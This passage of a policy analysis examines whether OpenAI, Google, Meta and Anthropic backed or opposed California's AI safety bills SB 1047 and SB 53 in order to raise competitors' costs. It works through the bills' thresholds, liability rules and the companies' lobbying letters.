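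Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the bill would soon cover many more models. It counted three that already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. This was the wrong threshold, because it applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. No publicly released model had yet reached the threshold for new models. The firm's argument about growth was stronger. At the rate it cited, 4.1-fold a year, a developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations for one model would use about 1.2 × 10^26 for its successor a year later.

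The letter compared the thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison fits the March version of SB 1047 better than the final text, because only the final text set a minimum cost. As computing became cheaper, the final text would have covered only developers that still spent more than the minimum. For example, on chips that perform 10^15 operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. At $4 an hour that costs about $111 million, which is above the minimum. At $2 an hour it costs about $56 million, and SB 1047 would no longer have covered the model.

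Andreessen Horowitz also warned that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would have to comply. It said the July version of the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. Under the final text, a startup that spent $50,000 adapting an open-weight model to read medical records would not have counted as a developer or had a developer's duties.

The firm's argument about legal costs for startups closely matched the theory of raising rivals' costs. It said that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel to prepare certifications under penalty of perjury, and that the market would become more concentrated. The final text dropped the perjury clause but still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. That cost would have been a greater burden for a newcomer that trained a covered model than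 for Google, but a startup below the thresholds would not have paid it.

In their letters, Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about whether the bill covered companies outside California. Wiener maintained that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was based. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text did not require a developer to do business in California, and that the US Constitution limits a state's power over conduct elsewhere. If competitors could have escaped the bill by leaving the state, it would have raised costs mainly for the companies that stayed, the opposite of what a supporter in California would want. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide the question.

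### Open-weight models

Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 favoured developers that keep their weights private. The dispute began over whether the shutdown rule applied to downloaded copies. Wiener replied that the rule covered only models in the developer's control. The firm pointed out that the July text included this limit for modified copies but not for the original model. The final text included it for both, so open-weight developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

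The liability rules were a greater problem for them. A developer would have had to consider what people might do with modified copies of a model, and could not have released it if those copies posed an unreasonable risk. A company that sells access to a private model can watch for misuse, block a customer or add safeguards later. An open-weight developer has to judge the risk before release, and users can then remove the safeguards. Nor could it have used its licence to shift liability to users, because the bill would have voided such terms.

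Several limits reduced this exposure. Developers had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Read literally, the definition of a modified copy included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would exclude the cheap fine-tuned versions that account for most of startups' and hobbyists' use of open weights. But a court might have treated this odd wording as a mistake, so a cautious developer could not have relied on it.

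This liability would have been the most plausible source of an indirect burden on startups. If Meta had kept its next large models private, startups could have kept using the older Llama models, which were below the threshold, but they would have had to pay Meta or one of its competitors for access to newer models. Such fees usually rise with use, so they would have increased the startups' marginal costs, as the model of a dominant firm and its small competitors requires. However, this burden depends on Meta withholding its models, and neither letter shows that the bill would have caused a developer to do so.

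### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 removed most of these burdens. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the bill left out SB 1047's safety procedures before training, yearly audits, shutdown capability and penalties based on computing costs. SB 53 mostly imposed a duty to disclose, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as having two levels.

The basic level applies to every frontier developer, including one that has only started training a model above the computing threshold. With each new model, the developer must publish a short transparency report covering details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It can include these in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not retaliate against certain whistleblowers.

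A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. It must also:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- give employees who manage serious risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

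The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 eased the law for smaller companies in particular. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared companies big enough to challenge the market leaders but still far smaller. They also cut the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation. Only developers above the revenue threshold can face that penalty, so it is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. A supporter trying to burden up-and-coming competitors would have wanted the opposite changes.

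*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. They also narrowed the whistleblower rules to cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, excluding contractors. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), argues that the late changes weakened safeguards critics had sought. The changes reduced what the law could cost any developer.

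SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so falling computing prices will bring smaller companies into its basic level. Those companies will have to publish little more than a product description. SB 53 requires the same reports from developers that release open weights as from those that sell access, but it doesn't ban risky releases or hold the original developer responsible for every modified copy.

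Some of the strongest objections to exempting small companies came from the bill's opponents. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association repeated the working group's warning that small developers can also build risky models. That objection also serves the interests of companies that must pay to comply, since the fixed-cost model predicts that they will want the rule to cover their exempt competitors.

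### SB 53 in force

Few companies have had to comply with SB 53. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, using data up to 2025, found that only three models met its thresholds and named OpenAI and xAI among their developers. Training runs have grown since, so the number is probably higher now. A developer that belongs to a group the size of Google, Meta or Microsoft easily passes the revenue test, so it meets both thresholds once it reaches 10^26 operations.

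Advice to affected companies mostly describes office work. JD Supra's *California SB 53* recommends setting up a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff, comparing current practice with the law, and publishing a framework. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies to check whether the law applies to them, then build the internal governance it requires. The law also requires yearly reviews and regular reports. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls this a continuous process and not "a one-time compliance moment". These costs are fixed even though they recur.

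The leading developers already did much of this work. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise existing practice and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own. The letter did not name Meta or xAI, but both had published safety frameworks earlier in 2025. The law made voluntary promises enforceable without requiring any of these companies to start from nothing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

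The cost could still rise, depending on how California applies the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists basic choices that will shape this, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. It describes a system in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and has ways to check the results. Two contributors have since joined affected companies, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI.

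New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), Illinois also requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits. A company that operates in all three states can reuse much of its paperwork, so California's law adds less to its costs than it would if it were the only such law.

### Which rivals could have been hurt?

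The case that the bills would have burdened rivals is weakest for ordinary startups. Both bills exempted them from the developers' duties, and SB 1047 could have raised their costs substantially only by making large open-weight models scarcer. SB 53 gives developers little reason to withhold those models.

SB 1047 would have burdened later entrants more than established developers, because its duties began before training. A newcomer would have had to write a safety framework, build a shutdown procedure and defend its systems against sophisticated attackers before it had a large model to sell. An established developer could have spread the same work over several products. Under SB 53, a newcomer only has to file the short reports and follow the basic rules on incidents and whistleblowers until its revenue passes $500 million. By then, the $10 million compliance cost in the earlier example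 would be less than 2% of its revenue.

SB 1047 would have burdened large developers most, especially those that released open weights or did less safety work than their competitors. Meta was the clearest example of an open-weight developer that could afford to train a covered model. The main burdens on such companies would have been liability, delayed releases and having a court compare their safeguards with a competitor's. The peer version of the theory requires burdens of this kind.

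SB 53 puts much less pressure on the same companies. It requires a large frontier developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk but sets no standard its methods must meet. A developer with a weak safety programme can publish a modest plan and follow it. Outsiders may criticise the plan when they compare it with a competitor's, but the law does not require the developer to match the competitor's spending.

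## Why did OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047?

In letters to lawmakers, OpenAI, Google and Meta gave different reasons for opposing SB 1047. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate frontier models, Google warned that the bill would make California a hostile place to develop AI, and Meta objected to liability for what other people do with open-weight models. Their private fears are harder to establish, and the best clues are the bill's text and how each company made its money.

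### OpenAI: federal rules, not state ones

OpenAI took no public position at first. On 21 August 2024, six days after Wiener softened the bill, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent him a letter opposing it. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) endorsed the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them.

Kwon's main concern was national security. SB 1047 would have made California's attorney general and a state board responsible for rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which he thought federal agencies were better equipped to manage. He argued that states would compete with the federal government for a small number of experts, and that their separate laws would form a "patchwork". He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

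Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right. Kwon did mention the safety frameworks and the state bodies that would oversee them, but he objected only to who would enforce the rules. He did not complain about testing, outside audits or liability, so his letter does not show whether OpenAI would have accepted the same duties in a federal law.

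Two former OpenAI employees answered Kwon a day later. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that the company's complaints did not seem to be "in good faith". They wrote that the federal bills OpenAI cited would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They called the predicted exodus from California contrived, because the bill applied to any company doing business there and because OpenAI's similar warning about the European Union's AI Act had not come true. They added that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul.

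Both men had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI on safety, so they were not neutral. They also cited no inside knowledge of why its executives opposed the bill. Their point about existing promises has independent support from staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), who found that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

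Turning a promise into a legal duty still burdens a company. It can postpone a promised test when a competitor is about to release a new model, but skipping a legally required test can lead to penalties and court orders. For example, Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures required. He and Saunders identified the model as GPT-4, which was probably too small for SB 1047 to cover. With a covered model, the same lapse could have broken the law, because the bill required developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

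So the bill put OpenAI's control over its release dates at risk, although Kwon did not give this as a reason. OpenAI sold access to its models, so delays would have directly reduced its revenue. If a new model brought in $50 million a week, six more weeks of testing would delay or eliminate $300 million in sales, 30 times the $10 million compliance cost in the earlier example.

### Google: a hostile place for AI

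The Markup reported that Google wrote to lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Google had registered as "oppose unless amended", but the August amendments apparently did not satisfy it, since CalMatters still counted it among the opponents when the bill passed.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that companies would leave the state. Wiener repeated that the bill would still cover companies that left, and recalled that technology companies had made the same threat over the state's 2018 privacy law and then stayed. His reply is about companies moving their headquarters, but Google's complaint was also about deployment. A company can avoid a state's law by not offering a product there, though in California it would give up a very large market.

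Google had more kinds of business at stake than OpenAI did. It trained its own models, rented computing power to other companies and had invested in Anthropic. The bill would have required its cloud business to run checks on customers and, in the June 2024 version, to follow the uniform-pricing rule.

TechNet, a trade association to which Google belonged, stated the objection to customer checks more clearly than Google did. In a letter to state senators on 8 May, published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), TechNet and nine other associations complained that cloud companies would have to collect customers' personal data, predict what customers intended to do and be able to shut down their work. Google probably shared this concern, but its membership of TechNet does not prove it.

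### Meta: liability and open weights

Meta made the most detailed public case of the three. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener a five-page letter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman supported developing the most capable models responsibly but objected that the bill held companies to standards that did not yet exist. Industry and governments were still working out how to test such models. The European Audiovisual Observatory also quotes his prediction that the bill would make AI less safe and add to "regulatory fragmentation".

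Sherman objected mainly to liability. He wrote that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers" (quoted in Industry Insider's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*) because they could be held liable for how other people used their models. According to the 2024 Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy*, he argued that this risk would discourage companies from releasing open models and could leave the market with only a handful of them. Startups would then find it harder to compete.

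Meta, one of the richest companies in AI, was thus telling lawmakers that the bill would concentrate the market. Its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote more bluntly that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). If LeCun was right and Meta wanted to burden startups, we would expect it to have supported the bill.

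Meta had a commercial reason to worry about SB 1047's rules on modified copies, which put its strategy of giving models away at risk. People had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup, and outside developers built products on them. Meta could afford to release them for free because it earned most of its revenue from advertising. A large community of users also made it less dependent on competitors' technology.

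These commercial motives are inferences. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, inferred a less flattering one, telling the San Francisco Chronicle (in a report republished by Industry Insider) that Meta was trying to avoid spending more time and money on testing. But Meta had already promised in Seoul to assess its models' risks. If it meant to keep that promise, it would have done much of the testing anyway, and the main new burden would have been liability.

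Sherman's remarks about startups also don't prove that Meta cared about them. Lawmakers are likely to have more sympathy for small businesses than for Meta, so a skilled lobbyist would stress the harm to small businesses whatever the real motive. The argument was still plausible. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress who opposed the bill, pointed out that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe because of European rules. That decision shows that Meta was prepared to hold back models because of regulation, although it may also have hoped to pressure regulators.

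Meta showed little interest in rewriting the bill. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, said in August that SB 1047 was "a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The company declined to discuss the amendments made that month.

The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM had launched, also opposed the bill. It argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers could not shut down a model that others had downloaded, and that the bill seemed meant to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. The final text addressed the first objection but kept developers responsible for modified copies.

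### Why liability can cost large companies more

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors, thought its opponents' real worry was liability. He told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". This was a guess about their motives, but economic reasoning supports it. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a rich company has more to lose from a very large damages award than a poor one.

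Suppose that every million customers add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that a developer's model causes a disaster, for which a court awards $5 billion in damages. A large developer with 10 million customers has a 1% chance of owing damages and can pay them in full. Its expected cost is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year, which is $5 per customer. A newcomer with one million customers has a 0.1% chance. If it owns only $500 million, it goes bankrupt after paying that much, so its expected cost is 0.1% of $500 million, or $500,000 a year, which is 50 cents per customer.

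The numbers are invented, but whenever damages could exceed what the smaller company owns, liability tends to add more to the larger company's cost per customer than to the smaller company's. The theory of raising rivals' costs requires the opposite. The largest developers might still have gained if the bill's fixed costs had kept newcomers out, but liability could easily have cost them more than they gained.

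The June version of SB 1047 would also have made it harder for a large company to protect itself by putting its models in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts could have ignored a company's corporate structure and held the whole group responsible if the structure had been set up to avoid liability unreasonably, or if it would have prevented the state from collecting a penalty. After a harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have ordered a developer to delete a model and its weights. A developer that had spent $1 billion training the model would have lost that entire investment. The ten associations listed deletion among the penalties they considered excessive.

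### Microsoft, the trade associations and the investors

A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral on the bill but preferred a national law. Microsoft had sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, according to The Markup, and it belonged to associations that opposed the bill. Since it had a large cloud business and a major investment in OpenAI, it faced some of the same costs as Google and OpenAI. Its neutrality is weaker evidence against the theory than outright opposition would be, but it still doesn't fit the prediction that the leading firms would support the bill.

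The ten trade associations openly opposed SB 1047. In their May letter, they argued that liability should rest with the person who meant to do harm. They also objected, as Newsom later did, that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger, and predicted that developers would probably move their training elsewhere.

The August amendments did not satisfy them. On 23 August the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) published a notice in which a coalition argued to Assembly members that the bill would affect far more than "Big Tech". Two weeks later the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill. They still objected to liability and shutdown requirements, and called the customer checks "industry-killing".

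Groups that spoke for smaller companies also opposed the bill. Engine, which represents startups, signed a request for a veto with the Chamber of Progress and six other organisations. In the letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, they objected to the bill's burdens. They also complained that legislators had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that might have helped small developers, to a feasibility study.

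In June, Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, told two committee chairs that the bill could "undermine competition", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). It also organised a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, which claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this false, because the criminal provision punished lying to the state about safety. The August amendments removed that provision. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a ready-made letter that Californians could send to their legislators.

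A few small companies raised their own concerns. Carlos Gaitan, the chief executive of Benchmark Labs, a San Diego weather forecasting company, admitted that SB 1047 did not cover his company, but feared that it might if his models grew, and that he could become liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts. Those fears were far-fetched, given the bill's cost threshold and its focus on catastrophes. A witness from a San Diego weather company, probably the same one, raised a more realistic concern in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the transcript of a June hearing. He said small companies could not build on a large model that might be shut down because someone else misused it.

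Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which opposed the bill, both owned stakes in OpenAI, as Transformer reported, and Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. A bill that reduced the value of either company would have cost these investors money, even if it had spared every startup they had invested in. Their opposition therefore doesn't reliably show what startups expected.

### Large and small firms on the same side

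Founders and startup investors opposed SB 1047. This fits prediction 5, that the rule's intended victims will oppose it, under the version of the thesis in which startups are the victims. But OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which contradicts prediction 1, that the largest firms will support the rule.

The failure of prediction 1 matters more because the theory of raising rivals' costs requires a firm that expects to profit from the rule and is willing to work to get it adopted. When the large firms also oppose the rule, the costs that small firms expect are enough to explain why the small firms oppose it.

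The companies could in principle have publicly opposed a bill they privately welcomed, but they would have risked helping to kill it. OpenAI wrote a letter and, according to Ghaffary (2024), also had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, as did Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz.

Meta argued that SB 1047 would discourage the release of open models. OpenAI and Google sold access to private models and stood to gain customers if Meta stopped releasing open ones, yet they opposed the bill too. This is a further difficulty for the theory of raising rivals' costs. Perhaps they doubted that Meta would stop, or thought the extra sales would not make up for their own liability, delays and compliance costs.

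The thesis fits better if the intended victims were peers, because it then predicts that OpenAI, Google and Meta would oppose the bill. But all three had promised in Seoul to assess and limit the risks of their models, and a company keeping those promises should have found the bill's safety procedures relatively cheap. Either they were doing less than they had promised, or they objected mainly to costs that testing alone could not remove, such as liability.

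Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, told the June hearing that responsible companies fall behind in the race when commitments are voluntary, and that a law would "level the playing field". This argument should have appealed to a careful developer, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not take it up. The peer version therefore needs a different company as the bill's supporter, and Anthropic is the only plausible candidate among the leading developers.

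### Were they waiting for a federal law?

A defender of the thesis could reply that the companies did want costly regulation, but from Congress. A single national law might have protected them better than a California one, especially if it required a licence and left less room for lawsuits. Their opposition to SB 1047 would then show only that they disliked that bill.

This defence would need evidence that the companies were backing a federal proposal at the time, that the proposal would have imposed substantial costs, and that those costs would have burdened rivals more. Evidence that the companies had good reason to expect it to pass would also help, and internal documents describing such a plan would be better still.

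The best evidence is Altman's request for federal licensing in May 2023. Fifteen months later, however, Kwon's list of federal measures that OpenAI supported contained three bills and did not include licensing. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the government's AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, the CREATE AI Act would have widened access to computing and other research resources, and the NSF AI Education Act would have paid for training in AI. As Kwon described them, none would have imposed safety duties on developers. The CREATE AI Act might have lowered costs for newcomers.

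Kwon also cited President Biden's executive order on AI and OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House. The ten associations said the order required companies training models that posed serious national risks to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. They wanted California to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, finished its work on testing. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, published by House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 pointed to the agency's guidance on managing AI risks. The companies could reasonably expect more federal standards, but standards and reporting duties are much weaker than a licensing regime that would keep rivals out.

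Congress was also unlikely to pass a costly AI law soon. Wiener told the June hearing that, apart from its ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Saunders and Kokotajlo said Congress had openly stated that it was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. In 2024, asking California to wait for Congress meant, in practice, accepting little binding regulation for the foreseeable future.

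The companies may still have sincerely preferred national rules. A developer that sells the same model in every state has good reason to want one set of requirements, because conflicting state laws could be expensive to follow even if each was modest. But such conflict was mostly a prediction in August 2024. The ten associations described SB 1047 as more far-reaching than any law in another country, so developers did not yet have to comply with many similar laws.

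Saunders and Kokotajlo also pointed out that Congress could override the California law by passing its own. A company expecting a favourable federal regime therefore did not have to defeat SB 1047 to get one. It might still have wanted to defeat the bill, because Congress could have copied California's rules, including those on liability. The defence therefore remains possible, but evidence that the companies wanted a costly federal regime in 2024 is still missing.

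OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 in August 2026 also can't show whether the companies objected to California's role or to SB 1047's duties themselves. The request came two years later, concerned a different law and was addressed to a state. A vote in Congress on SB 1047's own duties would have been a much better test, because the companies would have had to show which they objected to.

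## What did Anthropic and Elon Musk support in SB 1047, and why?

Anthropic refused to support SB 1047 in July 2024 and asked legislators to weaken it. In August it told Newsom that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Elon Musk backed the bill five days later in a post on X that didn't discuss any of its provisions. No other leading developer, or owner of one, spoke in favour of the bill, so only Anthropic and Musk could have been supporting it to burden competitors.

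### Anthropic's conditions, July 2024

Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter on 23 July that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it proposed, and said that it might or might not do so if they made only some.

Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that developers of frontier models should have a safety framework, tell the public honestly how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. It argued that without regulation, private companies do not have strong enough incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

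Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, which means penalties or court orders before any damage has occurred. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a penalty if a developer's framework did not give "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic worried that a state agency with less experience might require the wrong tests.

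Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would design and publish its own framework. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its framework, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weakness in the framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. In Anthropic's comparison, a laptop maker cannot prevent a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

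Suppose one developer tests thoroughly whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a competitor barely tests at all. Under the July bill, the state could have penalised the competitor straight away. Under Anthropic's proposal, the competitor would have faced no penalty as long as it published its minimal plan, followed it and avoided a disaster. A company that wanted to force careless competitors to spend more on safety would have had good reason to prefer the July bill.

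### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The table lists Anthropic's main requests. The middle column compares the 3 July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) with the version the Legislature passed at the end of August.

| Request of 23 July 2024 | Did legislators adopt it? | Whose costs would it have lowered? |
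|---|---|---|
| End most pre-harm enforcement | Mostly: penalties now required harm or an imminent threat, but court orders did not | All covered developers, especially those with weak safety programmes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though an existing agency took over some of its powers | All covered developers |
| Drop uniform pricing | Yes | Large developers and cloud companies, including Anthropic and its investors; small buyers lost a protection |
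| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | No | Cloud companies, including Anthropic's investors |
| Allow the threshold for covered models only to rise | No: the agency could move the computing threshold either way | Smaller firms close to the threshold |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, or less than 10% of the original model's cost if that is more | Mostly: a flat $10 million | Smaller firms |
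| Narrow the whistleblower rules and exclude contractors | Mostly not, but contractors no longer needed their own reporting channels | All covered developers and their contractors |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | No | All covered developers |
| Make the quality of a framework count when a court judges "reasonable care" | Yes | Developers with strong frameworks; it raised the legal risk for the others |

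Not every change that matched Anthropic's requests can be attributed to Anthropic. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that both startups and larger companies had complained about uniform pricing.

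The legislature moved away from what Anthropic wanted on court orders. The July text allowed these orders only after a model had caused harm or created an imminent threat, and the August amendments removed that condition. Calvin argued that the change would make little difference because California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

### Did Anthropic resist exemptions for small firms?

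Under prediction 3, a company trying to burden startups will resist exemptions for small firms. Anthropic asked for wider exemptions, because it wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for covered models but never to lower it. Google's and OpenAI's models would have exceeded a somewhat higher threshold anyway, so raising it would mainly have helped companies training their first very large models. Anthropic also warned that the Frontier Model Division, with its broad powers, might end up harming startups and independent developers.

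Anthropic's proposed exemption for fine-tuning, set at 10% of the original model's training cost, was more generous than the $10 million limit that legislators adopted. A covered model trained from scratch had, by definition, cost more than $100 million, so 10% of its cost would always have been more than $10 million. For example, a company adapting a model that had cost $500 million to train could have spent up to $50 million without taking on a developer's duties.

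This exemption could even have increased the burden on large developers. Axios reported that the original developer would be liable for cheaper modifications of its model, although the bill's odd definition of a modified copy left this uncertain. If Axios was right, each startup exempted by Anthropic's formula would have left companies like Anthropic with more responsibility.

The uniform pricing rule is the exception because it would have protected small developers, as the bill's supporters pointed out in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*. Anthropic wanted the rule removed because it had little to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market.

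The company also had a possible financial interest. Amazon and Google had invested in it, and both rent out computing power. If a cloud company charged a developer it partly owned $2.00 per chip-hour and everyone else $2.50, the developer would save about $14 million on the 28 million chip-hours in the earlier example of a covered model. The rule would have prohibited that discount.

Neither of Anthropic's letters mentions such a discount. The rule also allowed different prices for different quantities, so a startup renting a few hundred chips could still have paid a higher price than Anthropic. This request is the best evidence, of all the requests, that Anthropic was protecting its position against smaller firms, but the evidence is weak because startups had objected to the same rule.

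Dropping the customer checks would have helped Amazon and Google too, but it would have helped Microsoft, OpenAI's investor, in the same way. The sums were small, since a cloud company that broke the rule risked a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation. Anthropic said the checks should be dropped because they duplicated federal requirements.

### Did the requests widen the cost gap?

According to prediction 4, a supporter's amendments should raise its rivals' costs relative to its own. Most of Anthropic's requests would have lowered costs for every covered developer. A longer deadline for reporting incidents would have helped Meta as much as Anthropic. Ending most enforcement before harm occurs would have helped careless developers most, because they were the most likely to be penalised for failing to meet a standard. These requests count against the peer version of the thesis.

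Two details fit the peer version better. Anthropic wanted the state to keep its power to act against a developer that published no framework, and Anthropic had already published one while some of its competitors had not. The final text was weaker on this point than Anthropic had proposed, because a developer without a framework would have faced a court order but no civil penalty unless its violation caused harm or an imminent threat. But a competitor could have met Anthropic's condition cheaply, since each company could decide what its framework contained.

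The clause on the quality of frameworks could have cost competitors more. Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its framework fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". Because the field is young, best practice is largely whatever the most careful companies do, so each improvement Anthropic made could have raised the standard for everyone else.

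The July bill already required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions on whether a developer's framework was inferior, comparable or superior to those of similar developers, so the idea of comparing developers did not come from Anthropic's letter. Courts could have ignored those instructions, but the August amendments put the comparison into the proposed law itself.

Anthropic's readiness to accept liability can also look like a competitive move, since very large damages would have been a bigger threat to Google and Meta than to Anthropic. But they would have been a smaller threat to startups than to Anthropic, so liability was a poor way to hold startups back.

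Anthropic wrote that its changes could "broaden support" for the bill, so it may have asked for a milder bill because that was more likely to pass. Salop and colleagues' bidding model allows for this tactic, which would be consistent with the peer version. But Meta objected mainly to liability for what other people did with its models, and Anthropic wanted to keep that liability. If Anthropic had been trying to quiet the opposition, it would have offered to drop it.

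### The letter of 21 August: support or neutrality?

After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway" between the original version and the one Anthropic had suggested (Anthropic, 2024). The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still disliked the state's new power to set binding rules for auditors, the possibility of court orders before any harm, the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules.

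Many observers took this as support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic had "announced its support", with reservations. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill, wrote that Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version but "ultimately came out in support". Their reading was reasonable, because Anthropic had told a governor who would soon decide on the bill that it would probably do more good than harm, which is an argument for signing it.

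"Mild support" is the fairest description of Anthropic's position on SB 1047, although others called the company neutral and had grounds to do so. McKay reported in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* that co-founder Jack Clark said the letter "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits". Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, and the company's promise of support did not apply because several of its July requests remained unmet. A year later, by contrast, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was "endorsing SB 53".

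The letter's mildness is a problem for the thesis. A company that expected to profit from the bill should have been willing to push for it, and Anthropic could easily have added a sentence asking Newsom to sign. The mildness is also a problem for the view that Anthropic saw the bill as a vital protection against catastrophe, since a company that believed this should have pushed for it too. The most natural reading of the letter is that Anthropic expected a modest benefit from the bill and worried about how the state would enforce it.

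### Three passages that cut both ways

Amodei wrote that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", given the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse. This need not be an admission that Anthropic could afford costs that others could not, since any company assessing a bill honestly has to say whether it could comply. In July, Anthropic had already called its own safety framework a reasonable burden for any company with the resources to train a covered model, a group that included its large competitors and any newcomer with enough money.

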